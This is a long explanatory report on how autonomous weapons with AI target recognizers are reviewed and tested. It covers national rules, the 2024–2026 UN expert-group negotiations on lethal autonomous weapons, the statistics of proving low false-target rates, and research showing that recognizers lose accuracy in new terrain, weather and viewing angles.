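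JSP 936 mostly assigns responsibility. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer who answers for its use of AI, and the riskiest projects go to the top of the ministry for approval. Teams must plan assurance work for a system's whole life, from concept to retirement, to produce evidence and arguments that it is dependable.

The British standard for performance comes from ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022. AI systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure," and must perform as expected "within acceptable performance parameters." The ministry must keep reviewing and testing those parameters, especially if a system learns over time or moves to a new setting. Moving the munition from open steppe to farmland would count as a new setting and call for more testing. The word "demonstrably" helps reviewers because it requires the program to produce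 evidence rather than rely on an absence of complaints. But someone still has to decide what failure rate is "acceptable," as with the "acceptable levels" of failure in Directive 3000.09.

Australia has explained its practice in papers for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. A 2018 paper describes its Article 36 procedure. *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019) argues that control builds up through design, testing, training, rules on the use of force and evaluation after the action, rather than depending on one person at the moment of firing. The papers themselves create no duties, and the binding obligation behind them comes from Article 36.

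The layered approach is sensible for a weapon whose operator does not choose the individual target, but the layers are less independent than they look. The munition's instructors, the lawyers who draft its rules of use and the commander who launches it would all rely on the same error rate. If the testers measured that rate on unrepresentative footage, the instructors, lawyers and commander would all make the same mistake.

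Other governments' rules mostly cover procedure. Germany has an internal regulation for weapons reviews, and the Dutch defense minister takes advice from a standing committee. These arrangements determine who examines a weapon and when, but the reviewers decide how much testing is enough.

### The United Nations draft

Governments have tried to agree on such language internationally only under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or GGE on LAWS, spent 2024 to 2026 drafting "elements of an instrument," a phrase that leaves open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, described the goal in March as a non-binding text that could prepare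 the way for negotiations.

The wording had taken a fairly full shape in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft as it stood on December 18.

| Subject | Wording in December 2025 | Force of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | No use if effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires | Prohibition |
| Limits on use | Restrict target types, duration, area and number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects | "Should" |
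| Learning in use | The system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning" | "Should" |
| Legal review | Review new weapons, and changes with a "significant impact" on targeting functions or anticipated effects | "Should," in addition to existing legal duties |
| Testing | Test and evaluate, including by "realistic simulations" of use in operational environments | "Should" |
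| Data | Prevent and mitigate bias, including in data sets, as much as possible | "Should" |

The first row comes closest to a rule on predictability. It concerns effects in the circumstances of use, which is roughly what Arthur Holland Michel called operational predictability. A munition could therefore meet it over open water and fail it over a town, even with the same recognizer. The United States objected that the paragraph was unclear and duplicated another. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate could work with anticipating and limiting effects but opposed a new prohibition where existing ones already applied.

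The row on learning in use is narrower than it first appears. The munition's mission parameters are presumably its box, its time limit and its assigned class of target. A recognizer that kept adjusting its own weights in flight would leave all three formally unchanged, but it might change which objects it counted as armored vehicles. It is also unclear whether the score threshold is a mission parameter. A rule against learning during a mission would have to mention the model, and the December text does not.

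It also contains neither "predictable" nor "reliable." Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter from a disarmament group that follows the talks, notes that some participants complained in January that previously agreed language on predictability, reliability and traceability was missing. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, argued in March that people cannot adequately understand a weapon's effects without these qualities. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put the words back before the group's last session, which opened on August 31.

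### An argument about adjectives

Pakistan's delegate gave the most careful defense of the restored words. The text would require people to decide, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether its use will be lawful. In the United Nations transcript, he reasons that they can do this only if the weapon is predictable, meaning that they can anticipate its behavior. He adds that their decision means something only if the weapon is also reliable, meaning that it consistently behaves as they anticipated. Without traceability and explainability, investigators cannot establish who was accountable after a strike.

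Earlier in the same sitting, Russia had objected that it did not understand what these terms meant or how states would apply them, and had called a bare mention of them problematic. The objection suited Russia, which has resisted most limits on these weapons, but it was correct, because two states could agree to the same wording and run different tests. For example, a munition that misses every netted vehicle would be reliable in Pakistan's sense of the word but not in an engineer's.

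Britain's delegate conceded that "predictable," "explainable" and "traceable" are familiar technical terms with no distinct legal meaning. She wanted the text to require systems to be "sufficiently" predictable. Australia preferred a qualifier such as "adequately," so that a system would have to be predictable enough to inform the human judgment that keeps its use lawful. According to the United Nations transcript of the later sitting, Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the text required, and it supported adding one of the two adverbs. Adding an adverb does not define that standard, but Australia's version at least lets a reviewer ask whether the commander, with the test results available, could judge the attack in question. Ukraine, which was at war at the time, regarded the whole paragraph as common sense,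 since any responsible user wants a weapon that behaves reliably.

The delegates had a similar argument about testing. The chair thought "realistic simulation" was ambiguous and suggested dropping "realistic." He said earlier changes to the wording were meant to keep testing in simulations, so that weapons would not be tested on the battlefield. Russia proposed adding that the tests are meant to assess the weapons' performance. Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary," because other methods might establish a weapon's performance. Australia and Mexico supported restoring "realistic," and Mexico argued that tests have to reflect the unpredictability of real combat.

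Mexico was also willing to accept the ICRC's suggestion that the text refer to representativeness, which is the most useful of the proposed terms. A simulation can look realistic but omit objects the weapon may encounter, such as tractors. It is representative only if its objects, weather and countermeasures resemble those of the intended use in kind and in proportion. A reviewer can check this by listing what the simulation contains and comparing it with a list for the intended use.

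Russia wanted to delete the paragraph on second reviews of modified weapons because it said any legal review already covers them. Pakistan supported the paragraph, arguing that reviews of changes matter more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. Pakistan had the better argument for weapons with a learned component, because an army can replace the target recognizer without changing the airframe. The remaining dispute was over how large a change must be to require a second review. Stop Killer Robots had asked the group to delete "significant," and Britain proposed "material," which it called more familiar in legal reviews. On September 3 the chair told delegates that he now used "material" throughout the text, according to the United Nations transcript. Lawyers may know the term, but an engineer who has retrained a network has no reference for deciding whether a two-point rise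 in false targets over farmland is material.

The September 3 draft also kept the disputed terms and clarified what they meant in context. One delegation welcomed the draft's "prerequisites regarding reliability, predictability and traceability," according to another United Nations transcript.

### What the experts adopted

The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4. The following week, in den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting and described risk-reduction measures based on a requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. His summary, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, does not mention predictability or reliability, though the report itself may. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes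 and the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute.

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system." Before the adoption, according to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the group understood an exception for a "specific group of targets" to mean a grouping determined by the people planning the attack, not a class within which the system picks its targets. Directive 3000.09 makes almost the same distinction, and the camera-guided munition counts as autonomous under both.

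In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari suggests that the adopted wording might require Article 36 reviews of assets that are not weapons, because they may feed into an attack. He doubts that the delegates clearly intended this. Earlier drafts required a system's components to be "functionally integrated," but the adopted wording requires only that they operate together. In a network of sensors and weapons, one drone may spot a vehicle, a distant computer may classify it and a third machine may attack, and the combination can change from one hour to the next. The testing problem would be at least as serious, because a reviewer who has error rates for a munition's own camera has none for the same munition when it acts on another drone's video, and may not know beforehand which source it will use.

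The report has little legal force. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new obligations and that "must," as used in the paragraph on legal reviews, refers only to duties each state already has. On that reading, a state that is outside Protocol I and accepts no customary duty to review weapons could endorse the paragraph without conducting any reviews. Turkey also reads the limit on changing mission parameters as permitting autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human authorized beforehand.

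The ICRC (2026) had asked for considerably more in a working paper for the final session. It wants a binding treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons designed or used to target people and restricts the rest to military objectives "by nature." That restriction would simplify a reviewer's work. A tank is a military objective because of what it is, and software may be able to identify one from a camera image. A bus becomes a military objective only through its use, such as carrying troops, and an overhead image would show little evidence of that use.

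The Convention's review conference in Geneva, which ended on November 21, had to decide whether to negotiate such rules. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Because the Convention works by consensus, a single party can also block any text that the next two years of talks produce.

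## How much can a finite number of tests prove?

Suppose testers show the munition's recognizer 1,000 civilian vehicles, and it mistakes none for a target. This is strong evidence against an error rate of 1 in 100, because a recognizer with that rate would make no mistakes in only about 4 of every 100,000 such tests. It is weak evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000, because a recognizer with that rate would make no mistakes in 37 percent of such tests.

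If trials are independent and each has the same probability of failure, *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a run with no failures, testers can exclude, with confidence *C*, any *p* for which this chance is at most 1 − *C*, or 0.05 at 95 percent confidence. At that level, a recognizer with an excluded error rate would fail the test at least 95 times in 100, but this does not mean that a recognizer that passes has a 95 percent probability of being good enough.

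Taking logarithms shows that *n* must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the denominator is close to −*p*, so testers need about 3/*p* clean trials. Equivalently, *n* clean trials give an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Clean trials at 99% confidence |
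|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

### A mission over a busy road

Suppose the recognizer mistakes one in 1,000 civilian vehicles for a target, and the munition encounters 500 civilian vehicles on a mission. If the errors are independent, the chance of no error is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent, which leaves about a 39 percent chance of at least one false target. The munition might find a real tank first and never attack the wrong vehicle, but a reviewer can't count on that.

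To bring the chance of a false target below 1 percent in a mission of 500 vehicles, the error rate must fall to about 2 in 100,000 vehicles. Showing this at 95 percent confidence takes about 149,000 trials without an error. Counting whole missions gives the same answer, because ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 at the same confidence takes 299 missions without an error, or about 149,000 vehicles.

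This is a modest goal by the standards of aviation software. If the mission lasts an hour, the munition may produce a false target about once in 100 hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) classed anything that fails more than once in 1,000 hours as having low reliability. They were concerned with software for jobs such as aircraft control, where the requirement might be a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy of such a system would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

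Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. Some engineers record how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolate. For one program, this method predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last would take 340,000 years. The other is to run tests faster than real time. This helps little with flight-control software, which already handles ten or more inputs a second, but it can work for a system that receives inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly.

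The recognizer is closer to the second case. A computer can process stored footage of 149,000 vehicles far faster than a munition could fly over them. It is harder to get correctly labeled footage of that many different vehicles in the right conditions. Butler and Finelli noted that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it, and this is certainly true if people have to label the footage.

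In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars cause deaths at no higher a rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were 20 percent safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing it.

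Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" depends on the size of the fleet and the rarity of the event. Ten thousand cars could cover the 275 million miles in under seven weeks, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would be enough to test the rate of reported crashes. The munition's false-target rate is more like a crash rate than a death rate, so testers could realistically measure it under one set of conditions.

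### When the recognizer fails a test

A recognizer that barely meets the standard will almost always fail a test that allows no errors. To have a 95 percent chance of completing 2,995 trials without an error, a recognizer would need a true error rate of about 1 in 58,000, far lower than the 1 in 1,000 that the test is meant to establish.

Testers can allow some failures if they run more trials. For a given number of failures, they find the largest failure probability *p* that would still give them a 5 percent chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) uses a bound of this form and notes that statisticians cannot improve on the corresponding interval without adding randomness. A program office therefore needs further assumptions or evidence to get a tighter bound from the same trials.

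| Failures allowed | Trials needed to exclude 1 in 1,000 | Chance that a recognizer with a true rate of 1 in 3,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 37% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 53% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 65% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 74% |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 2,995 clean trials and see one error, they can exclude only error rates above about 1 in 630. They cannot extend the test each time an error appears and still claim 95 percent confidence, because repeated attempts give a bad recognizer extra chances to pass. If engineers correct the fault and retrain the model, testers have to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different recognizer.

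### Terrain, season and sensor state

An error rate applies to a particular mix of conditions. Suppose the army wants to use the munition in four types of terrain, in all four seasons, and with a lens that is clean, dusty or wet. That makes 48 combinations. Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 in each combination takes 48 times 2,995 trials, or about 144,000. For the stricter standard of 2 in 100,000, the total is more than 7 million.

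Testers might instead spread 2,995 trials evenly over all 48 combinations, or about 62 trials in each. If there are no errors, they can rule out an average error rate of 1 in 1,000 across that mix, but for any single combination they can rule out only rates above nearly 5 percent. A recognizer might, for example, make no errors except in snowy forest with a wet lens, where it mistakes 2 percent of civilian vehicles for targets. Its average error rate would be 1 in 2,400, which meets the standard, and it would have a 29 percent chance of making no errors in the test. But on a mission past 500 civilian vehicles in those conditions, it would mistake ten of them for targets on average.

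The risk of wrongly approving a recognizer also depends on the approval rule. If a reviewer approves the munition only when it passes in all 48 combinations, a recognizer that is too error-prone in even one of them has at most a 5 percent chance of approval. If the reviewer approves each combination separately, and the recognizer has an error rate exactly at the limit in all of them, two or three will pass by luck on average.

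Testers can save trials by merging conditions, but they need a reason to think that the recognizer performs similarly in all of them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists among its main challenges that "black box" AI components have unknown performance in untested scenarios. An easier remedy is to narrow the conditions in which the weapon must work. An army that wants the munition only for summer desert, and checks the lens before launch, needs one set of trials instead of 48.

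### What the trial counts assume

The arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and come from the conditions of use, and that the system stays the same. If test scenes differ from the battlefield, or an update replaces the model, the bound no longer applies to the weapon in use.

Even a careful test can include trials that aren't independent. Suppose testers film 150 buses on 20 passes each and report 3,000 error-free trials. If the recognizer always makes the same decision about the same bus, they have only 150 independent trials, and the upper bound on the error rate is about 2 percent instead of 0.1 percent. The correct bound is probably between the two, depending on how much the light and angle changed between passes. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count each classifier decision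 as a trial, rather than each camera sample, and still call independence approximate "at best."

Dependence also changes the forecast for a mission. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the munition averages half a false target per 500 civilian vehicles whether or not the errors are independent. If a dirty lens causes most of the errors, they will cluster, so fewer missions will have a false target than the 39 percent expected with independent errors, but some will have several. Counting whole missions as trials avoids this problem if the missions are independent, which 300 flights over the same road on the same afternoon would not be.

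### Launches, carried flights and simulations

A live launch tests the whole weapon, including the dive, the fuze and the crew's procedures. Each launch destroys a munition, so testers can run only a few. Forty launches without a failure put an upper bound of about 7 percent on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence. Testers also cannot launch armed munitions over occupied buses, so live trials supply little evidence about civilian traffic.

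In a captive-carry flight, the munition stays attached to an aircraft while its camera and recognizer run, and testers record what it would have attacked. One flight along a highway might pass 500 civilian vehicles in real dust and glare, so about 300 varied flights could supply the 149,000 encounters in the example. These flights leave out the final dive, when the view changes quickly, and they rarely include enemy vehicles or an enemy trying to deceive the camera.

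Simulation can supply both, in large numbers. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) permits simulation when real threats are unavailable, or when scale or safety rules out a live test. DOT&E, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, concluded in its report for fiscal 2024 that dedicated operational tests alone cannot adequately evaluate software and AI models. It also wants testers to validate simulations with live data.

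Under the manual, an operational test agency accredits a simulation for a stated use, and only in the part of the operating envelope where it has been validated. The accreditation plan must set the acceptable uncertainty at the start. Testers then follow the manual's "predict, live test, refine" cycle. For the munition, they might simulate a flight over a tank under netting at dusk, record the scores it predicts, and fly the real camera over a matching scene. If the real scores differ, they correct the simulator and try again on a different scene.

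Whether the recognizer responds to rendered pictures as it does to camera footage matters more than how real the pictures look to a person. A realistic picture of a bus may lack the sensor noise that causes the recognizer to misidentify a real bus.

The Department of Defense's companion manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), requires an independent test set that testers do not share with the developers. The set may contain real data, synthetic data or both. If developers had access to it, they could adjust the threshold until every test picture passed, and the result would prove very little. The set must also include examples unlike the training data, which help testers find weaknesses. But the overall error rate then depends on the mix of examples the testers chose, so they need to reweight it before applying it to a mission.

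### How simulator error enters the bound

The real failure rate is at most the simulated failure rate plus the rate at which the weapon passes a simulated encounter but fails the matching real one. If the recognizer completes 10 million simulated encounters without an error, the rule of three puts its simulated error rate below 3 in 10 million. But if the simulator might miss a real error once in 1,000 encounters, the bound on the real rate is about 1 in 1,000, and another 10 million runs would barely lower it.

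To show that the simulator misses a real error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, testers need to run 2,995 real trials, each paired with a simulation, without the simulator missing an error. Testing the recognizer directly would take the same number of real trials. Simulation is still useful for finding faults and choosing which real tests to run, but it can't replace most of the real trials needed to support a claim about rare errors.

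*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* bases its main bounds on an exact simulator and independent runs, but states that these assumptions "will never exactly hold." It also gives bounds that allow for a specified gap between simulation and reality, though someone has to justify the size of that gap. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) measures both how far the simulated starting situations differ from real ones and how far events then develop differently. It requires more real trials when the system's true average performance is closer to the limit, so a recognizer that barely meets its limit needs many, however well it did in simulation.

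Testers can run fewer real trials if they add simulations and correct for the simulator's errors. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) ran a small number of paired real and simulated trials of robots handling objects, estimated the simulator's bias from the pairs, and used it to correct a much larger set of simulations. They needed 20 to 25 percent fewer hardware trials to get a similar confidence interval for real performance. Simulation gave no benefit when the gap between simulated and real results was too large. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, uncorrected simulated success rates cannot provide a valid interval for real performance.

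### Counting what testers already knew

The zero-failure formula leaves out everything known about a weapon before the first trial. Bayesian methods start from a stated degree of belief about the failure rate and update it with the test results. A 95 percent figure from these methods is the probability that the claim is true, given the starting belief and the data.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, replied to Kalra and Paddock with a conservative version. An assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90 percent confidence that a car meets a safety goal, and the method uses the least favorable distribution consistent with that belief. If the assessor is 90 percent confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show that the cars are at least as safe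 as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's figure was 275 million. If the assessor is only 10 percent confident, the requirement rises to 476 million.

The same formula applies to the munition. Suppose the engineers aim for an error rate of 1 in 10,000, and the reviewer wants 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

| Confidence before testing that the recognizer meets the engineers' goal | Clean trials needed |
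|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The reduction in tests in the first row comes entirely from the starting belief, so a reviewer should examine that belief as closely as the tests. Zhao and colleagues justify strong confidence in a car partly by its simple safety subsystems, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. The munition's timer and geographic limit are similar, but neither can distinguish a bus from a troop carrier. A track record would be a better basis. If nine of the last ten recognizers from the same team had met their goals in later use, a starting belief of 90 percent might be reasonable.

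Failures greatly reduce an assessor's confidence under this method. Salako and Muhammad extended it to classifiers that make two kinds of error, such as false targets and misses. In one of their scenarios, no amount of clean testing can restore confidence after a single failure. The assessor in that scenario assumes a minimum overall error rate but no minimum for each kind of error, so a good classifier might almost never make the kind just observed. If the assessor assumes a minimum for each kind, a finite number of further trials can restore confidence. They also found that logs that don't record the type of each failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. The munition's test records should therefore count false targets and missed tanks separately.

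Evidence also transfers poorly to new conditions. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, cars have driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, and the assessor is 99 percent confident that a second city is no more dangerous. The cars still need to drive about 19 million miles there without a death. If the assessor is only 80 percent confident, they need about 170 million, more than the first city required, because the strong starting belief applied only to the first city. An army moving the munition from desert to farmland would have the same problem. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, one of the paper's co-authors conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove.

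### Stopping early and searching for rare errors

In a sequential test, testers check the results as they arrive and stop when the answer is clear. This saves the most trials when the weapon is bad. A recognizer that errs once in 100 vehicles will make its first mistake after about 100 trials on average, and testers then have little reason to run the other 2,900 trials of a 3,000-trial test. But they need a method designed for repeated checks, because ordinary confidence intervals are valid only at a sample size chosen beforehand.

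*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) builds such a method around imaginary bets. For each possible failure rate, a bettor wagers on the next real trial, using simulations to choose the stakes. If that failure rate is the true one, the bettor has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money, so testers can exclude any rate for which the bettor reaches that amount. Only real trials settle the bets, so the result is valid even if the simulators are poor. In experiments on synthetic data and real robots, the intervals of remaining failure rates were about 52 percent narrower than those from existing methods, and about 32 percent narrower with 30 or fewer trials.

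These savings do not reduce the minimum number of clean trials. Under Chen and Weng's betting rules, a clean trial can multiply the money wagered against a failure rate *p* by at most 1/(1 − *p*). Multiplying the starting money by 20 against a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes at least 2,995 clean trials, even with perfect simulators.

Rare-event methods reduce the number of simulated runs needed by splitting a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) uses this approach because, in plain simulation, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the event's probability. For the recognizer, testers could first estimate how often a civilian vehicle scores above 0.4, then how often those vehicles score above 0.6 after small changes to the scene, and then how often those score above the threshold of 0.8. If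 these rates are 1 in 20, 1 in 50 and 1 in 50, the overall rate is 1 in 50,000. In the ideal case, 5,000 runs at each step would give about the same precision as 2 million plain runs.

Another method, importance sampling, simulates difficult cases more often than they occur and gives each one less weight. If snow-covered tractors make up 1 percent of real encounters but half of the simulated ones, each error on a tractor counts as one-fiftieth of an error. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) cites uses in autonomous driving and aircraft collision avoidance, and adds guarantees for a finite number of samples. But the weights depend on knowing how often each kind of case really occurs. If tractors actually make up 3 percent of encounters, the estimate of errors involving them will be too low by a factor of three.

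In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests automated driving, practitioners said they already use methods that split rare failures into steps, but that these methods are limited in scenarios with many variables. A camera image has far more variables than a traffic scenario described by speeds and distances. Splitting also works best if the recognizer approaches an error gradually. If a tractor's score jumps from 0.1 to 0.97 when a branch crosses the picture, there may be no intermediate scores for the method to follow, and the simulation could miss the error.

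## Why can a weapon that passed its tests behave differently in the field?

Error-free trials, however many are run, can show that a target recognizer has a low error rate only in conditions like those of the test. Suppose a munition mistakes 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for targets in tested conditions, and a tenth of the civilian vehicles it encounters in the field are in untested conditions. If it mistakes 20 percent of those for targets, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.1 percent, which is about 21 times the rate in the test.

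Unfamiliar surroundings can make *u* large, as can an accidental pattern in the training pictures, an enemy who changes what the camera sees, or a combination of weapons and crews that nobody has tried together.

### New places, weather and viewing angles

The best-known military case is a US Air Force test of an experimental target recognizer, which Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021 and Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost straight above. By Simpson's estimate, it was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time," although its confidence was 90 percent.

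Simpson blamed the training data, which is plausible, but he gave the figures in spoken remarks, and the article does not report the number of images or define accuracy. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell which change lowered the accuracy. In a 2026 article for Air Force Times, Katie Livingstone attributes the 25 percent figure to "real conditions," although Simpson was describing a test.

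Researchers can test a classifier by changing one condition at a time. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) presents images of 40 civilian vehicle types made with synthetic aperture radar, which builds up a detailed picture of the ground as the aircraft carrying it moves. The researchers trained ten classifiers and tested them under various changed conditions. Guessing would be right 2.5 percent of the time.

| Change between training and testing | Lowest and highest accuracy among the ten classifiers |
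|---|---|
| None | 76% to 96% |
| Different radar band | 61% to 89% |
| Different polarization of the radar waves | 49% to 85% |
| Steeper view from above | 22% to 43% |
| Cluttered scenes instead of open ground | 13% to 34% |
| Different side of the vehicle facing the radar | 15% to 29% |

The best score fell by 7 points with a new radar band and by more than 60 with new scenes. Losses vary just as much with thermal cameras. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) found that one drone detector's score fell very little on another data set. But detectors trained on grayscale footage scored below 0.095 out of 1 on a data set where a detector trained on that data set's own footage scored 0.418. A reviewer who knows only that the sensor or the terrain has changed needs a new test to tell how much accuracy the weapon has lost.

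Part of the drop in the radar results has other causes. The classifiers trained on about 68,000 images for the test with no change, but on fewer than 20,000 for the change of scene. The test with no change was also easy because it split the images at random. Shaya (2026) points out in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that images of one vehicle from neighboring angles are almost duplicates, and that a random split puts them in both the training and test sets.

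*Generalization Limits in Vehicle Re-Identification* (Ben Mabrouk, Tadros and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar flaw in data sets for finding the same vehicle in different pictures. Vehicles of the same make, model and color appeared in both the training and the test sets. Most of the leading methods struggled when tested on vehicle types that were absent from training.

Shaya varied the radar's downward viewing angle while keeping the amount of training data constant, to isolate the effect of the angle. Networks trained at a single angle classified 83 to 89 percent of vehicles correctly at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees, and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help.

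A munition that searches at a shallow angle and attacks in a steep dive goes through a change of this size in seconds. The loss may be smaller for its camera, because photographs usually depend less on viewing angle than radar images do.

Image detectors can also perform worse in places they weren't trained on. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) trained four car detectors on aerial photographs of New Zealand and tested them on photographs of Utah. The detectors scored 53 to 63 on average precision, a scale up to 100 that combines how many cars a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. Adding synthetic pictures of Utah to the process raised the scores to between 69 and 75. To make those pictures, the team needed real images of Utah labeled by whether they contained a car, so an army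 using this method would need comparable images of the battlefield before the battle.

Weather can matter as much as geography. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, the US military's Maven targeting software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30 percent of the time. The software may have improved since then.

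### Cues that came with the label

A recognizer can also score well by using something other than the vehicle, such as the road surface under it. To measure this, Shaya blacked out the vehicle in every training and test picture and counted how often a network still identified the vehicle correctly.

The first data set was MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ten military vehicles from the 1990s that researchers still use as a standard test. The network got 99.1 percent right with whole images. With the middle of each image blacked out, leaving only a thin frame of ground, it still got 73.3 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, a newer data set with five kinds of scene, it got 63.3 percent right without seeing the vehicle. Radar specialists have known about the problem in MSTAR since at least 2004, but ATRNet-STAR has it too.

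The shortcut stopped working when the scene changed.

| What the network saw | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Hiding the background lowered the network's score by 2 points in familiar scenes and raised it by 8 in new ones. A program office that chose its recognizer by ordinary test scores would have picked the version that did worse in the field. Reliance on the background explains only part of the failure, because the score of a network shown only the vehicle still fell from 94.7 percent in familiar scenes to 30.8 percent in new ones.

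Shaya's check takes only two extra training runs, but it covers only one possible misleading cue, the background. Testers also need to find cues that they did not think of. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this search with models that handle both images and text. Their method groups test pictures by shared features so that testers can see which groups contain many errors. On photographs of dogs, it identified the rain, blur and other disturbances that the researchers had added. On pictures of military vehicles filmed in Ukraine, the groups largely matched the three source videos, a division the researchers already knew about.

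### How much larger models help

Larger models do better, but published tests on military and overhead images still show serious losses in performance. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), part of a project funded by the European Defence Fund, tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 video frames. The frames showed people and vehicles, including tanks and howitzers, sometimes half hidden by trees. They were not public, so none of the detectors could have been trained on them.

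Larger detectors generally scored higher than smaller ones, but the best average precision was only 29.3. Extra training on civilian drone footage raised one detector's score on aerial frames from 17.5 to 27.1 but lowered its score on frames filmed from the ground from 26.9 to 18.9. Some of the low scores reflect strict marking, under which a detector could lose credit for a tank if its box left out the gun barrel.

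Training on huge, general picture collections has not solved the problem either. Fang and colleagues also tried three detectors that accept any object name as a text prompt, but these scored only 9 to 18 on the Utah photographs, far below the ordinary detectors trained in New Zealand. Alblas and colleagues had a large image-and-text model classify military vehicles from the Ukrainian videos without any training for the task. It got 81 and 88 percent right on two of the videos but only 45 percent on the third, which had poor picture quality. The data set held just 289 pictures from three videos, so it is closer to three independent trials than to 289.

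For radar, Shaya tested SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It matched the ordinary network on whole MSTAR images, but with the vehicle blacked out it got 79.2 percent right and the ordinary network got 73.3 percent, so SARATR-X had learned more from the background. In new scenes, SARATR-X got 16.8 percent right. A different training recipe might change that figure, since the two networks ranked in the opposite order in the original ATRNet-STAR tests.

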